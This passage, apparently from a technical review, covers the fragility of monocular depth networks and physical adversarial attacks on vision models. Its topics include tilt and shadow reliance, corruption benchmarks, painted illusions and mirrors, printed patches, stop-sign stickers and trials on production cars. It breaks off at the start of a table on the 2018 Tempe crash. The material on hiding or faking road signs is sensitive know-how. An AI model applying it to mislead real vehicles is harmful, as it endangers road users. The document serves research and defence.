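Relying on position makes the estimate sensitive to the camera's tilt. Suppose the camera in the street photograph is 1.5 metres above the road and has a focal length of 720 pixels, so f · Y = 1,080. The van 10 metres away then meets the road 108 pixels below the horizon, and the house 40 metres away meets it 27 pixels below. If the camera tips down by one degree, everything in the image moves up by about 720 × tan 1°, or 12.6 pixels. A network that still measured from the old horizon position would get 95.4 pixels for the van and 14.4 for the house, and would estimate their distances as 11.3 and 75 metres.

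In general, an uncorrected upward shift of s pixels changes the estimate from Z to

Z′ = Z / ( 1 − s·Z / (f·Y) )

so the relative error grows with distance. At about 86 metres, an object's base would reach the old horizon, and the formula would place the object infinitely far away. Tipping the camera up by one degree has the opposite effect and brings the house to 27 metres.

MonoDepth corrected for part of the tilt. Van Dijk and de Croon compared the true height of the horizon in unaltered KITTI pictures with the height implied by the network's depth maps. The slope was 0.60, where 1 would mean full correction and 0 none. The horizon varied by only about 10 pixels either way in these pictures, and errors in the laser data used to locate it could have lowered the slope. The researchers therefore also cropped the pictures at different heights to imitate tilts of up to two or three degrees,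 which gave a slope of 0.71. If a network left 29 percent of a one-degree tilt uncorrected, the formula would give 10.3 metres for the van and 46 for the house. Estimated distances to obstacles changed with the cropping. MonoDepth also corrected only partly for a camera leaning to one side.

### The shadow under the car

MonoDepth often failed on unfamiliar objects, even though the position formula doesn't depend on what an object is. When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road, the depth map showed flat road in their place, yet a plain black triangle appeared as an obstacle. Detection depended on a strong edge where the object met the ground. Cars in KITTI nearly always have a dark shadow beneath them, and adding one under the fridge and the dog made MonoDepth detect both, although it cut the fridge off at the gap between its doors. A car reduced to its bottom and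 side edges still appeared almost whole, but it became two thin objects when the bottom edge was also removed.

These examples come from only a few pictures, but a larger test also suggests that contrast matters more than colour. MonoDepth's absolute relative error (AbsRel) on KITTI rose only from 0.124 to 0.130 when the pictures were converted to greyscale, but it rose to 0.244 when every object was filled with the average colour of its class, which removed the light and dark areas within it. An ordinary KITTI score could not have revealed the dependence on shadows, because almost every car in the test pictures has a shadow.

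MonoDepth was trained on one dataset, and later networks have been trained on far more varied pictures. *DepthCues* (Danier, Aygün and colleagues, 2024) tested what 20 large vision models had learned about six depth cues: height relative to the horizon, shadows, occlusion, perspective, known size and the gradual change of texture with distance. The researchers kept each model fixed and trained a small network on its internal features to solve tasks such as locating the horizon or deciding which of two objects was really larger. Depth Anything V2, a widely used depth network, had the best average score. DINOv2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion came in the top five without any training on depth. No model did well on all six cues. Recent models trained on single pictures were weak on texture, where models trained on several views of the same scene did better.

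Models that did well on these tasks also tended to have features that were useful for predicting depth. But a model can contain information about a cue without using it to estimate distance. MonoDepth's features may have encoded a car's size even though shrinking the car left the estimate unchanged. The tests with pasted cars are therefore stronger evidence of what a depth network relies on. Depth Anything V2 has learned the six cues, but it may not weight them sensibly.

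### Snow, noise and blur

To test depth networks on poor images, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *RoboDepth*, adapted the method of ImageNet-C. They applied 18 corruptions at five severities to 697 KITTI test pictures, which gave the 62,730 pictures of KITTI-C. The corruptions cover weather and lighting, blur and other camera faults, and noise and compression. An indoor version has 39,240 pictures, without fog, frost or snow. The benchmark combines two common measures into one score:

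depth estimation error = ( AbsRel + 1 − δ₁ ) / 2

where δ₁ is the share of pixels at which the larger of the predicted and true depths is less than 1.25 times the smaller. MonoDepth2, a successor to MonoDepth, had an AbsRel of 0.115 and a δ₁ of 0.877 on clean pictures, so its score was 0.119. The table compares it with MonoViT, a later network that combines information from across the whole picture. Each corrupted score is an average over the five severities.

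| Corruption | MonoDepth2 | MonoViT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.099 |
| Snow | 0.511 | 0.275 |
| Impulse noise (stray black and white pixels) | 0.389 | 0.293 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.384 | 0.310 |
| Darkness | 0.280 | 0.243 |
| Frost | 0.277 | 0.213 |
| Defocus blur | 0.244 | 0.180 |
| Motion blur | 0.216 | 0.163 |
| JPEG compression | 0.196 | 0.154 |
| Fog | 0.155 | 0.116 |
| Brightness | 0.130 | 0.106 |

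Snow raised MonoDepth2's error the most, more than fourfold, followed by noise. Noise affected MonoViT more than snow did. The low error in fog may not hold in real fog, because the software that added the fog used only the photograph, without the distances, and so could not make the fog thicken with distance.

Low error on clean pictures was a poor guide to performance on corrupted ones. A network called RA-Depth and a high-resolution version of MonoViT both had an AbsRel of 0.096 on clean pictures, but their average scores on corrupted ones were 0.288 and 0.187. MonoDepth2 was less accurate than RA-Depth on clean pictures but did better on corrupted ones, with a score of 0.256. For ImageNet classifiers, by contrast, accuracy on the original images closely predicted accuracy on shifted ones.

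Training a network on one type of corruption helped it handle that type, but training on severe weather or blur could make it worse at handling other types. In a competition that Kong and colleagues ran in 2023, the best entry had an absolute relative error (AbsRel) of 0.121 on corrupted outdoor pictures, compared with 0.221 for MonoDepth2.

Depth foundation models, which are trained on very large and varied datasets, start from a much lower error but still lose accuracy. Huang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generalization of Depth Estimation Foundation Model via Weakly-Supervised Adaptation with Regularization*, tested Depth Anything V2 on six corruptions at the highest severity. Its AbsRel rose from 0.084 to 0.132 on KITTI and from 0.046 to 0.106 on NYU, a set of indoor scenes. These figures are not directly comparable with RoboDepth's, which cover more corruptions and all severities.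 The version Huang and colleagues tested predicts only relative depth, so the figures measure errors in the shape of the scene, not in distance in metres.

On real night-time driving pictures, the same model had an AbsRel of 0.185. In a separate driving collection, it did better in fog, at 0.090, than in sunshine, at 0.157, probably because the streets were different. Comparing weather conditions therefore requires pictures of the same place. Huang and colleagues also adapted the model using a little data from each new setting, which lowered its AbsRel on corrupted KITTI pictures from 0.132 to 0.105. But the adaptation pictures had the same kinds of corruption as the test, so this is evidence only about preparing for known conditions.

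### Changing one part of a scene

Nugent, Wu and colleagues at Princeton (2025) tested nine depth networks on computer-generated scenes, changing one thing at a time, because real scenes change in ways that a filter over a photograph cannot imitate. *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* uses 38 scenes, each built around a chair, desk, cabinet, fish or cactus. Twelve types of change, such as moving a lamp, rolling the camera or covering a chair in floor tiles, produced 13,693 variants. In most cases, the group scored the networks' predictions only on the main object.

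They distinguish two kinds of robustness. Accuracy stability concerns how much a network's error varies between versions of a scene, and self-consistency concerns how much its prediction varies. For N changed versions of a scene,

accuracy instability = (1/N) · Σᵢ ( eᵢ − ē )²

self-inconsistency = (1/N) · Σᵢ d( xᵢ, x₀ )²

where eᵢ is the error on version i, ē is the average error, xᵢ is the predicted depth map, x₀ is the prediction for the original scene and d is the relative difference between two maps. The sum for accuracy also includes the original scene. Suppose a network misjudges the left half of a desk by 4 percent under one lamp and the right half by 4 percent under another. Its AbsRel is 0.02 both times, so its accuracy is perfectly stable, yet it has given two different shapes for the same desk. Self-consistency makes sense only where the true depth of the object stays the same,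 apart from a rotation or a change of scale.

The table gives averages over all nine networks, or over the five suited to the self-consistency test. Lower is better.

| Change | Average error | Accuracy instability | Self-inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom, with the camera moved to keep the object the same size | 1.94 | 0.55 | – |
| Camera roll | 2.06 | 0.42 | 2.42 |
| Object bent or opened | 1.68 | 0.40 | – |
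| New materials throughout the scene | 1.71 | 0.37 | 2.04 |
| Camera pan or tilt | 1.72 | 0.35 | – |
| Object partly hidden by bars | 1.97 | 0.35 | – |
| Lighting | 1.72 | 0.18 | 1.44 |
| Object enlarged, with the camera moved to match | 1.72 | 0.18 | 1.12 |

Camera changes disturbed the networks far more than lighting changes did, even though the new lighting included strong shadows. Zooming made the error three times as unstable. Geometry may explain part of that, because a chair is shallower relative to its distance when the camera is farther away, and this alone can change the relative error. Camera roll allows a fairer comparison because it only rotates the true depth map, and it was still clearly worse than lighting on every measure. However, roll and lighting changes can't be measured on a common scale, so the ranking depends partly on the ranges the researchers chose.

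Depth Pro, from Apple, had the lowest average error overall, but its error varied more under camera roll than that of any other network. For one rotated picture of a fish, it predicted that the middle of the body was closest to the camera, although the head was closest. UniDepthV2 was the most stable on average, but it predicted a flat surface for a desk with an unusual bump that Depth Pro detected. A network that always predicts the typical shape of a desk will be consistent, but it will miss anything unusual about a particular desk.

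Before scoring an object, Nugent and colleagues adjusted the scale, and usually the shift, of the predicted depth to fit the object's true depth, so the results concern the object's shape. If a small tilt changed a network's depth estimate for a whole chair from 3 metres to 4, the network could still get a perfect score. This benchmark would therefore largely miss the error that van Dijk and de Croon found in MonoDepth.

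### Deliberate changes to pixel values

An attacker with a depth network's parameters can search for the most harmful change to a picture, which none of these tests does. As in attacks on classifiers, the attacker can follow the gradient of the depth error with respect to the pixels. The attacker can also choose a false depth map and alter the picture to minimise the difference between that map and the network's output. In 2020, Alex Wong and colleagues showed that barely visible changes could make a whole scene appear nearer or farther, or remove a chosen object from the depth map while leaving the rest almost unchanged.

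The average error can be a poor measure of an attack's harm. Rescaling the predicted depths to match the true ones before scoring hides an attack that lengthens every distance by the same proportion, and an attack that removes one small pedestrian barely changes AbsRel, the average relative error. A useful test therefore has to report the error on the target object, in metres, as well as the average. These attacks assume that the attacker can edit the image file, while other researchers have used printed patches placed in the scene.

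### Painted holes

Pictures that artists made to mislead people can also mislead depth networks, without any search for adversarial inputs. In *The 3D Mirage*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) collected 468 photographs of street paintings, murals and large advertisements that suggest depth on a flat or nearly flat surface. They marked each illusion by hand, excluding any real people or objects standing on it. They also cropped each photograph in four ways to remove much of the surroundings, which gave 1,872 pairs of a full picture and a crop.

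The benchmark has no measured depths, so it scores how sharply the predicted surface bends inside the marked area and how much this bending changes between the full picture and the crop. It measures bending from the differences between neighbouring slopes. In a control test, a picture containing an illusion scored about 861 for bending, and an edited version without the illusion scored about 54. The table gives the scores for two generations of Depth Anything.

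| Size of network | Depth Anything | Depth Anything V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 460 | 1,007 |
| Base | 483 | 881 |
| Large | 495 | 995 |

The newer generation did about twice as badly at every size, although it estimates depth better on ordinary tests. Bigger networks were not clearly better either. Comparisons between families are less reliable, because a network that outputs depth could score worse than one that outputs inverse depth for the same correct answer, unless the tester converts the outputs first. By the position formula, inverse depth changes linearly down a picture of a flat road, while depth follows a curve. The scores also adjust for the range of depths within the marked area, so they do not give the height of a false bump in centimetres.

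Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small add-on for Depth Anything V2 that smooths its predictions in the marked areas and leaves the rest unchanged. The bending score fell from 995 to 59. Because the training penalised almost the same quantity that this score measures, a separate set of illusions with known depths gives better evidence. On that set, AbsRel fell from 0.14 to 0.03. A network trained to flatten painted bumps might also flatten real ones. With the add-on, results on ordinary depth tests changed little, but Nguyen and colleagues have not tested it on potholes, kerbs or speed bumps.

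### Screens, mirrors and the meaning of depth

A poster of a corridor, a mirror reflecting one and an open door leading into one can all produce the same picture. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (Karim, Samin and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve depth networks on such cases. On 123 pictures with mirrors, the networks placed the nearest physical surface behind the glass in 36.9 percent of cases on average. A second test used 404 photographs of printed sheets, posters and monitors, and counted a network as fooled if its median error was larger inside the illusion than outside it. The networks were fooled 33.4 percent of the time, and individual rates ranged from 21.8 to 68.3 percent.

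Under this rule, an average of 33.4 percent does not by itself show that illusions are a special problem. Even if illusions were no harder than their surroundings, the error inside them would be larger about half the time by chance. The rate also differed widely between types of illusion. Networks were fooled by 59.1 percent of posters placed beside real objects, but by fewer than 12 percent of pictures on monitors. The median error on the posters was 13.4 percent, in a subset of answers that also includes pictures that did not fool the networks. The mirror result is easier to interpret because it counts cases where a robot relying on the depth map would expect free space where there is glass.

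Whether that answer is a mistake depends on what "depth" is for. Karim and colleagues define it as the distance to the first surface that would stop a physical probe, which is the right definition for anything that moves. But a photographer focusing on a reflected face has to set the lens for the whole path of the light, from the face to the mirror to the camera, and software that blurs the background of a portrait needs that longer distance too. A window is harder because the pane and the garden behind it are both real, so some newer networks return several depths for one pixel. Training data can also cause the mistake, because a laser sensor whose beam bounces off a mirror may record the distance to the reflected object.

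This defence works less well for street paintings. Someone turning a photograph of a painting into a 3D film might want the painted hole to look deep, but a car needs it measured as flat road, and a network can't give both answers for the same picture. The defence also doesn't excuse a network that measures the same stretch of road as flat in the full picture and bumpy in a crop, because no single definition of depth makes both answers right. Developers could avoid much of the confusion by stating which surface their network should measure and testing it against that surface.

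### Moving the camera or declining to answer

If two scenes produce exactly the same picture, no network can distinguish them using that picture alone. Moving the camera can help. If it moves sideways by t metres, a point Z metres away shifts across the picture by f · t / Z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 720 pixels and a move of 10 centimetres, every point on a poster of a corridor 2 metres away shifts by 36 pixels. In a real corridor that extends from 2 to 10 metres away, the near end also shifts by 36 pixels, but the far end shifts by only 7.2.

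Karim and colleagues built a system called Intervene3D around this idea. It runs a depth network on one picture, then predicts how the picture would change after each available camera movement if the camera were facing a real scene, a flat panel, a mirror or a pane of glass. It chooses a movement, compares the new picture with these predictions and keeps the explanation that fits best. If no available movement could distinguish between the remaining explanations, it gives no answer, which researchers call abstention.

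The choice of movement matters when there are more than two explanations. Suppose one movement would separate three pairs of explanations by 10, 10 and 0.5 pixels, and another would separate each pair by 3. The first has the larger total but leaves one pair unresolved if the system needs a difference of at least 1 pixel. Intervene3D therefore picks the movement whose smallest separation is largest. In simulated scenes, this rule answered 61.0 percent of cases, compared with 43.1 percent for the rule based on totals. With exact measurements, every answer was right under both rules. A version of the system without the option to abstain gave confident answers for 76.4 percent of the scenes that no available movement could resolve, compared with none when it could abstain.

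Results on real pictures were more modest. Karim and colleagues tested all twelve depth networks on 135 marked areas in photographs of posters, sheets and monitors taken from several positions. One movement reduced the median error in the distance to the surface from 4.35 to 2.98 percent. It helped every network, but made the result worse in 9.3 percent of cases. Where the two explanations gave clearly different distances, the system chose correctly 64.4 percent of the time, and it made mistakes only by treating a panel as a real scene. On recordings from a hand-held camera, it correctly identified a monitor in 90.2 percent of cases and a mirror in 87.7 percent. With randomly chosen movements, it correctly identified the mirror in only 33.3 percent.

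A small change in viewpoint often does not give the system enough information to answer correctly. With two fixed cameras 63 millimetres apart, it abstained on 69.8 percent of pictures. For monitors that filled the frame, it was right in only 2.5 percent of the cases it answered, because it estimates a flat panel's position from its surroundings, and these monitors stood in front of the wall. A robot that got no answer this often would need another sensor or a safe way to wait. The system also had help that a robot would lack, since people had marked the suspicious areas in advance and stereo measurements outside those areas set the scale.

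Abstention also depends on having the right explanation on the list. Karim and colleagues added a check that rejects every explanation if none predicts the new picture to within 2 pixels. For strongly curved mirrors, which were not on the list, the check reduced wrong answers from 56.8 to 12.4 percent. For surfaces that distort light like water, it rejected every explanation in only 4.2 percent of scenes, because one of the listed explanations, usually a flat mirror, fitted closely enough in nearly all the others.

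## Trials with printed patches and altered signs in the physical world

Someone who wants to fool a passing car's vision model usually has to change the scene, for example by putting stickers on a stop sign or a printed sheet on a parked van, because they cannot edit the image files inside the car. The car's camera then photographs the scene from a position the attacker does not control.

### What a printed pattern has to survive

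Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, list the obstacles to attacking a classifier with an altered road sign. The distance and angle change as a car approaches the sign. Light and weather vary, and dirt may cover the sign or the lens. The attacker can alter the sign but not the background behind it. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, and cameras may not register very faint differences, so a physical pattern generally has to be more visible than a digital one.

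A camera also records less detail from farther away. If its focal length is 720 pixels, one pixel covers 1.4 centimetres of a sign 10 metres away and 5.6 centimetres of a sign 40 metres away. A stop sign 76 centimetres wide spans about 55 pixels at 10 metres but only 14 at 40 metres, where any part of the pattern smaller than 5.6 centimetres blends into its surroundings.

### Photographs of altered pictures

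Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether ordinary digital attacks still work after printing. They printed altered ImageNet pictures on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone and gave the cropped photographs to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They did not account for the printer or the camera when designing the changes. The table shows the classifier's accuracy for three attacks. One takes a single step along the gradient, one takes many small steps, and one takes many steps towards the class to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability.

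| Attack | Largest change per value | Altered files | Photographs of altered prints | Photographs of unaltered prints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 16/255 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| One step | 4/255 | 33.3% | 52.9% | 72.5% |
| Many steps | 16/255 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Many steps | 4/255 | 12.7% | 48.0% | 63.7% |
| Least likely class | 16/255 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |
| Least likely class | 4/255 | 9.8% | 75.8% | 76.8% |

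At 16/255, the attack that caused the most errors on the digital files caused the fewest on the printed pictures. Each figure comes from about 100 pictures, so chance could shift it by up to 10 points, but the reversal is larger than that. Kurakin and colleagues think many-step attacks depend on subtle combinations of pixel values, which printing and photography destroy. In separate tests, blur, noise and JPEG compression undid many more of the attacks than changes in brightness or contrast did.

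An attacker can also choose which pictures to print. When the researchers printed and photographed only pictures that had fooled the classifier with high confidence in digital form, its accuracy on the photographs fell to 5.1 percent for the one-step attack at 16/255. Accuracy was 87.5 percent for the least-likely-class attack, so high confidence on the digital image did not guarantee that an attack would survive printing.

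The researchers photographed the page under mild conditions, holding the phone roughly straight above it in normal indoor light. Software then used markers in the corners to straighten and crop each picture. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats the experiment with six pictures and an iPhone 13 Pro, but uses the classifier's responses to the photographs to guide the attack. Changes of at most 16/255 reduced accuracy to zero in many cases. Distortion from the printer was the main obstacle.

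### Moving cameras and simulated views

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, objected that a car photographs a sign from more than one position. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper, photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and ran the photographs through YOLO, a detector, which finds the objects in a scene as well as labelling them. YOLO found signs altered by a many-step attack 45 percent as often as unaltered ones from 0.5 metres, but 96 percent as often from 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car would misread such a sign only within a small range of distances and would get most video frames right.

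The experiment was a weak test of that claim. YOLO found only 28 percent of the unaltered signs from 1.5 metres, so an attack could cause few additional failures. Greater distance also did not always weaken the attacks. With one pattern designed to fool a traffic-sign classifier, recognition fell from 70 percent of the normal rate at 0.5 metres to 23 percent at 1.5 metres, probably because the pattern was coarser. Most importantly, none of the attacks was designed to work at more than one distance.

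In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) simulated many views of an object, varying the distance, angle, light, camera noise and printed colours. They looked for an adversarial pattern that worked well on average across these views, rather than in a single picture. A wider range of views generally required a more visible pattern.

The researchers tested the method on two 3D-printed objects, photographing each 100 times from many viewpoints. Inception v3 labelled a turtle as a rifle, the randomly chosen target, in 82 photographs. It gave another wrong label in 16 and the right one in 2. For a baseball with "espresso" as its target, the figures were 59, 31 and 10. The classifier recognised unaltered copies of both objects every time. In simulation, 200 altered objects received their target label in 83.4 percent of views on average. However, the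 researchers had access to the classifier's parameters, and the test did not require finding the objects in a busy scene.

Eykholt and colleagues took a similar approach to full-size road signs, using real photographs and simulated changes. They attacked two classifiers they had built. LISA-CNN distinguishes 17 kinds of American sign, and GTSRB-CNN was trained on German signs plus American stop signs. An attack succeeded if the classifier labeled the stop sign as a particular speed limit sign.

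| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Still photographs | Frames from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | – |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The still photographs were taken from 15 positions, between 1.5 and 12 metres from the sign and at angles of up to 60 degrees. The graffiti stickers failed to fool the model at five of these positions, all within about 3 metres of the sign. For the moving tests, the researchers mounted a phone on a car, started about 76 metres from the sign and drove towards it at no more than 20 miles per hour. The results showed that a changing viewpoint does not always defeat an attack.

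### From classifiers to detectors

The test did not check whether a car's vision system could find the sign in a scene, because the researchers cropped every picture to the sign by hand. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), the group that had raised the first objection, ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos of the same signs. Both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

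Lu and colleagues argued that careful cropping removes most of the effect of distance and angle, since every sign ends up centred and the same size. A detector draws its own box, often slightly off, so the pattern lands in a different place each time, and the detector can also use the sign's surroundings. Results from Eykholt and colleagues give this argument some support. When they cropped the pictures less precisely, the success rate of their art stickers dropped to 70 percent on LISA-CNN and 60 percent on GTSRB-CNN. But the two detectors also differed from the classifiers that the stickers were designed to fool, so part of their resistance may have been due to poor transfer between models.

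The paper said that there was not yet evidence of a physical object that could fool a detector. Within two months, in December 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) reported physical objects that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, though the method required large changes to the objects. Eykholt and colleagues also reported a successful attack on YOLO with an improved version of their method. The objection had been right about the attacks of mid-2017, but these later results showed that physical attacks on detectors were possible.

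### Patches that change estimated distance

In *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (2020), Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues present what they believe was the first attack on such networks in real scenes. They designed patches to make a network output a fixed distance, either 3 or 150 metres, wherever the patch stood, then printed the patches and photographed them in real surroundings. The patches made a 2018 network by Guo and colleagues output false depths in the area they covered, even when tilted by 15 degrees.

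A 2019 network by Lee and colleagues was harder to fool. A patch meant to appear 150 metres away had almost no effect near the bottom of the picture but worked better near the top. This would be expected if the network relies heavily on vertical position, as van Dijk and de Croon found MonoDepth does. Yamanaka and colleagues present their results as depth maps without giving errors in metres, so they show that the attack can work but not how dangerous it would be.

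Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches*, claim a much larger effect, an average depth error of 18 metres on a target car from a patch covering about a ninth of it. They got this figure by digitally pasting pictures of cars, with and without the patch, into KITTI scenes and running MonoDepth2 on the edited images, not by testing on a real street. Their detailed results give the error as 19.18 metres. In one example, the unaltered car had an average estimated depth of 6.77 metres, so an error of that size would place it about 26 metres away.

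For the real scenes, Zhao and colleagues parked a car 7 metres from the camera and reported errors of more than 7 metres, with one car or several in view. If the error made the car seem farther away, the network placed it at more than twice its true distance. That error is serious but well short of 18 metres, and the paper gives no average over the real photographs. They add that strong light, rain and snow weaken the effect.

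The paper's error formula divides by the original depth, which would give a ratio, but the text reports the error in metres. The paper also claims that the patch affected over 98 percent of the car, but this figure includes even very small changes in depth. In the same pasted scenes, a patch by Yamanaka and colleagues caused an error of only 1.45 metres, but they had designed it for other networks, so this comparison exaggerates the new patch's improvement. A patch from another earlier study caused an error of 16.68 metres, close to that of the new patch.

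### Tests on production cars

Carmakers do not publish the networks in their cars, so an attacker has to work from a substitute model. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, describe an early attempt by the security unit of Harman, a car supplier. They altered speed-limit signs to fool their own classifiers, then drove a production car past printed versions. They expected fewer than 5 percent of the signs to transfer to the car, but they report that such signs could fool it consistently. The trial used only one car, so it does not establish whether others have the same weakness.

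Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test on four borrowed or rented car models from 2023 or 2024, described in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025. One model recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs, and one recognised both, making five functions to test. They tried three published sign-hiding attacks on each function and designed each attack on two different substitute detectors, for a total of 30 combinations.

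They drove each car towards the sign at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons, and repeated every combination three times. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign to the driver when it should have. Without an attack, the cars displayed the sign every time.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack had no effect in any run. The exceptions were two of the six attacks, which succeeded in all three runs against the stop-sign function of the car that recognised both kinds of sign. None of the six worked against the same car's speed-limit function. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers when the attacks transferred to other models.

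Published success rates were a poor guide to which attacks would work. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8 percent, failed on every car, although its inventors had reported success against an unnamed commercial model. One of the two attacks that worked had a published rate of only 18.9 percent. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three attacks because the inventors had not released their code. When tested on the original kind of model, the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals or better.

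Three failures in a row for one combination prove little, because an attack that works half the time would produce them in one case out of eight. But such an attack would also give a mixture of successes and failures three times out of four, and none of the 30 combinations did. Most of the attacks therefore probably worked nearly always or hardly ever under these conditions. The runs shared the same printed signs and similar light, so they are weaker evidence of how the attacks would perform on a cloudy day or with another print.

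The small number of car models limits the study more. One of the four tested proved vulnerable. Even if the four had been a random sample of all models, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share that are vulnerable would run from about 1 to 81 percent. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They added up all the sales of five brands, including one they didn't test, as if every model from a brand used the same system. The study is good evidence that a production car can fail completely and that success in the laboratory often doesn't carry over to production cars, but it can't be used to estimate how many cars on the road are vulnerable.

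### Sign memory and the arithmetic of whole systems

The original papers mostly reported the share of video frames in which an attack fooled the model, but a driver or a control system needs the right sign at the right time. Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. They showed a stationary car a sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign, waited for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had stood. In every run, the three cars responded as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for three seconds at most.

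With such a memory, one correct detection is enough to defeat an attempt to hide a sign, while one false detection is enough to make a fake sign succeed. Suppose the car has m separate moments at which it could detect and store a sign. If an attack succeeds at moment i with probability pᵢ, and the moments are independent, then

hiding a real sign succeeds with probability p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ

showing a fake sign succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₘ)

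An attack that hides a sign with probability 0.9 at each of ten moments hides it at all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. A fake sign that fools the model with probability 0.1 at each moment fools it at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. The first attack would score nine times as high as the second in a frame-by-frame test, but the second is nearly twice as likely to fool the car.

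Wang and colleagues used a version of these formulas to rescore the three attacks. They printed the altered stop signs, recorded them outdoors and ran laboratory detectors on the recordings. The "same model" columns show results for the detector that the attack targeted, and the "other models" columns show the average over six other detectors. RP₂ is the detector attack that Eykholt's group developed. SIB dates from 2019 and FTE from 2022.

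| Hiding attack | Same model, average of frames | Same model, with memory | Other models, average of frames | Other models, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP₂ hid the sign from its target model in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10 percent of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A car with a memory of earlier detections would probably detect the sign on that stretch. Memory helps attacks that create fake signs, however. The version of SIB that makes a false stop sign appear fooled the target model in far fewer frames than the hiding version did, but its calculated success rate with memory was 87.6 percent.

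These results depend heavily on the assumption of independence. Neighbouring frames share the same light, viewing angle and printing faults, so an attack that works at one moment is more likely to work at the next. If success at all ten moments depended entirely on such shared conditions, hiding would succeed 90 percent of the time and the fake sign 10 percent, as in a single frame. Real rates should fall between these and the rates for independent frames. A car that required several matching detections before storing a sign would also be harder to fool with a fake one.

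A slower car has more chances to detect a sign. If a car needs one second to detect and store a sign, it has about 22 chances over 50 metres at 5 miles per hour, but only four or five at 25. Under the same assumptions, an attack that succeeds 90 percent of the time on each chance would hide the sign throughout the approach about 9 percent of the time at 5 miles per hour and 62 percent at 25. The slow drive on the car park roof may therefore have made the cars look more resistant to hiding attacks than they would be in ordinary traffic. Higher speed could also blur the pattern and weaken the attack, so confirming this would require a test at that speed.

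The car trials also do not establish that memory caused the 28 failures. All six attacks failed on the one car without a lasting memory, and the only car they fooled had such a memory. The cars may use models very different from the substitutes, which could also explain the failures. Wang and colleagues did not test fake signs on the four cars, although they cite a 2024 study that reported an effect on one Tesla model. They measured what the car displayed to its driver, not whether it would brake or drive through a junction.

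### Simulators and vision-language driving models

Testing a whole driving system on a public road would be dangerous, so researchers often use simulators. *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey by Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), lists 14 physical attacks on systems that interpret camera images. Of the five from 2024 or later, three used the driving simulator CARLA and two used existing collections of images. The four attacks listed with "real-world data" all date from 2021 or earlier. The list somewhat understates the number of real-world trials, since it gives only training datasets for the stop-sign stickers that Eykholt and colleagues tested from a moving car. Even so, researchers often call an attack "physical" because of the kind of change the attacker makes, even when they tested it only in simulation or on existing images.

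A simulator can repeat one approach to a junction thousands of times and follow an error through to a collision, which a trial with four borrowed cars on a roof cannot do. But the simulator's rendering determines how a printed pattern looks at each distance and in each light, and changes in distance and light defeated many early attacks in the physical world. A collision in the CARLA simulator is therefore stronger evidence of how a driving system reacts to a false detection than of whether a real sticker would cause one.

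Some newer driving systems use vision-language models. Li and colleagues warn that many of these models share image encoders, such as CLIP, so a weakness in one encoder can affect every system built on it. But the 2025 attack on CLIP that they list is digital, as were the attacks in the CVPR 2026 competition on driving questions, where teams altered the files from six cameras. A sticker on one sign would appear in only one or two of those six views, and its pattern would have to work after printing, at a distance and in changing light. The competition therefore did not test whether a printed pattern could mislead such a model on the road.

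## What records from deployed systems show

Staged trials show what a vision system can be made to do, but not what goes wrong in ordinary use. Investigators learn that by working backwards from crashes, which have many possible causes. The sensors may miss an object, the software may detect it but mispredict its path, the planner may not trigger braking, and the driver may be looking at a phone. Only a failure to detect or recognise the object is direct evidence that perception is fragile.

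### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 45 miles per hour. In the table, "lidar" refers to the car's laser scanner.

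| Seconds before impact | Sensor | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
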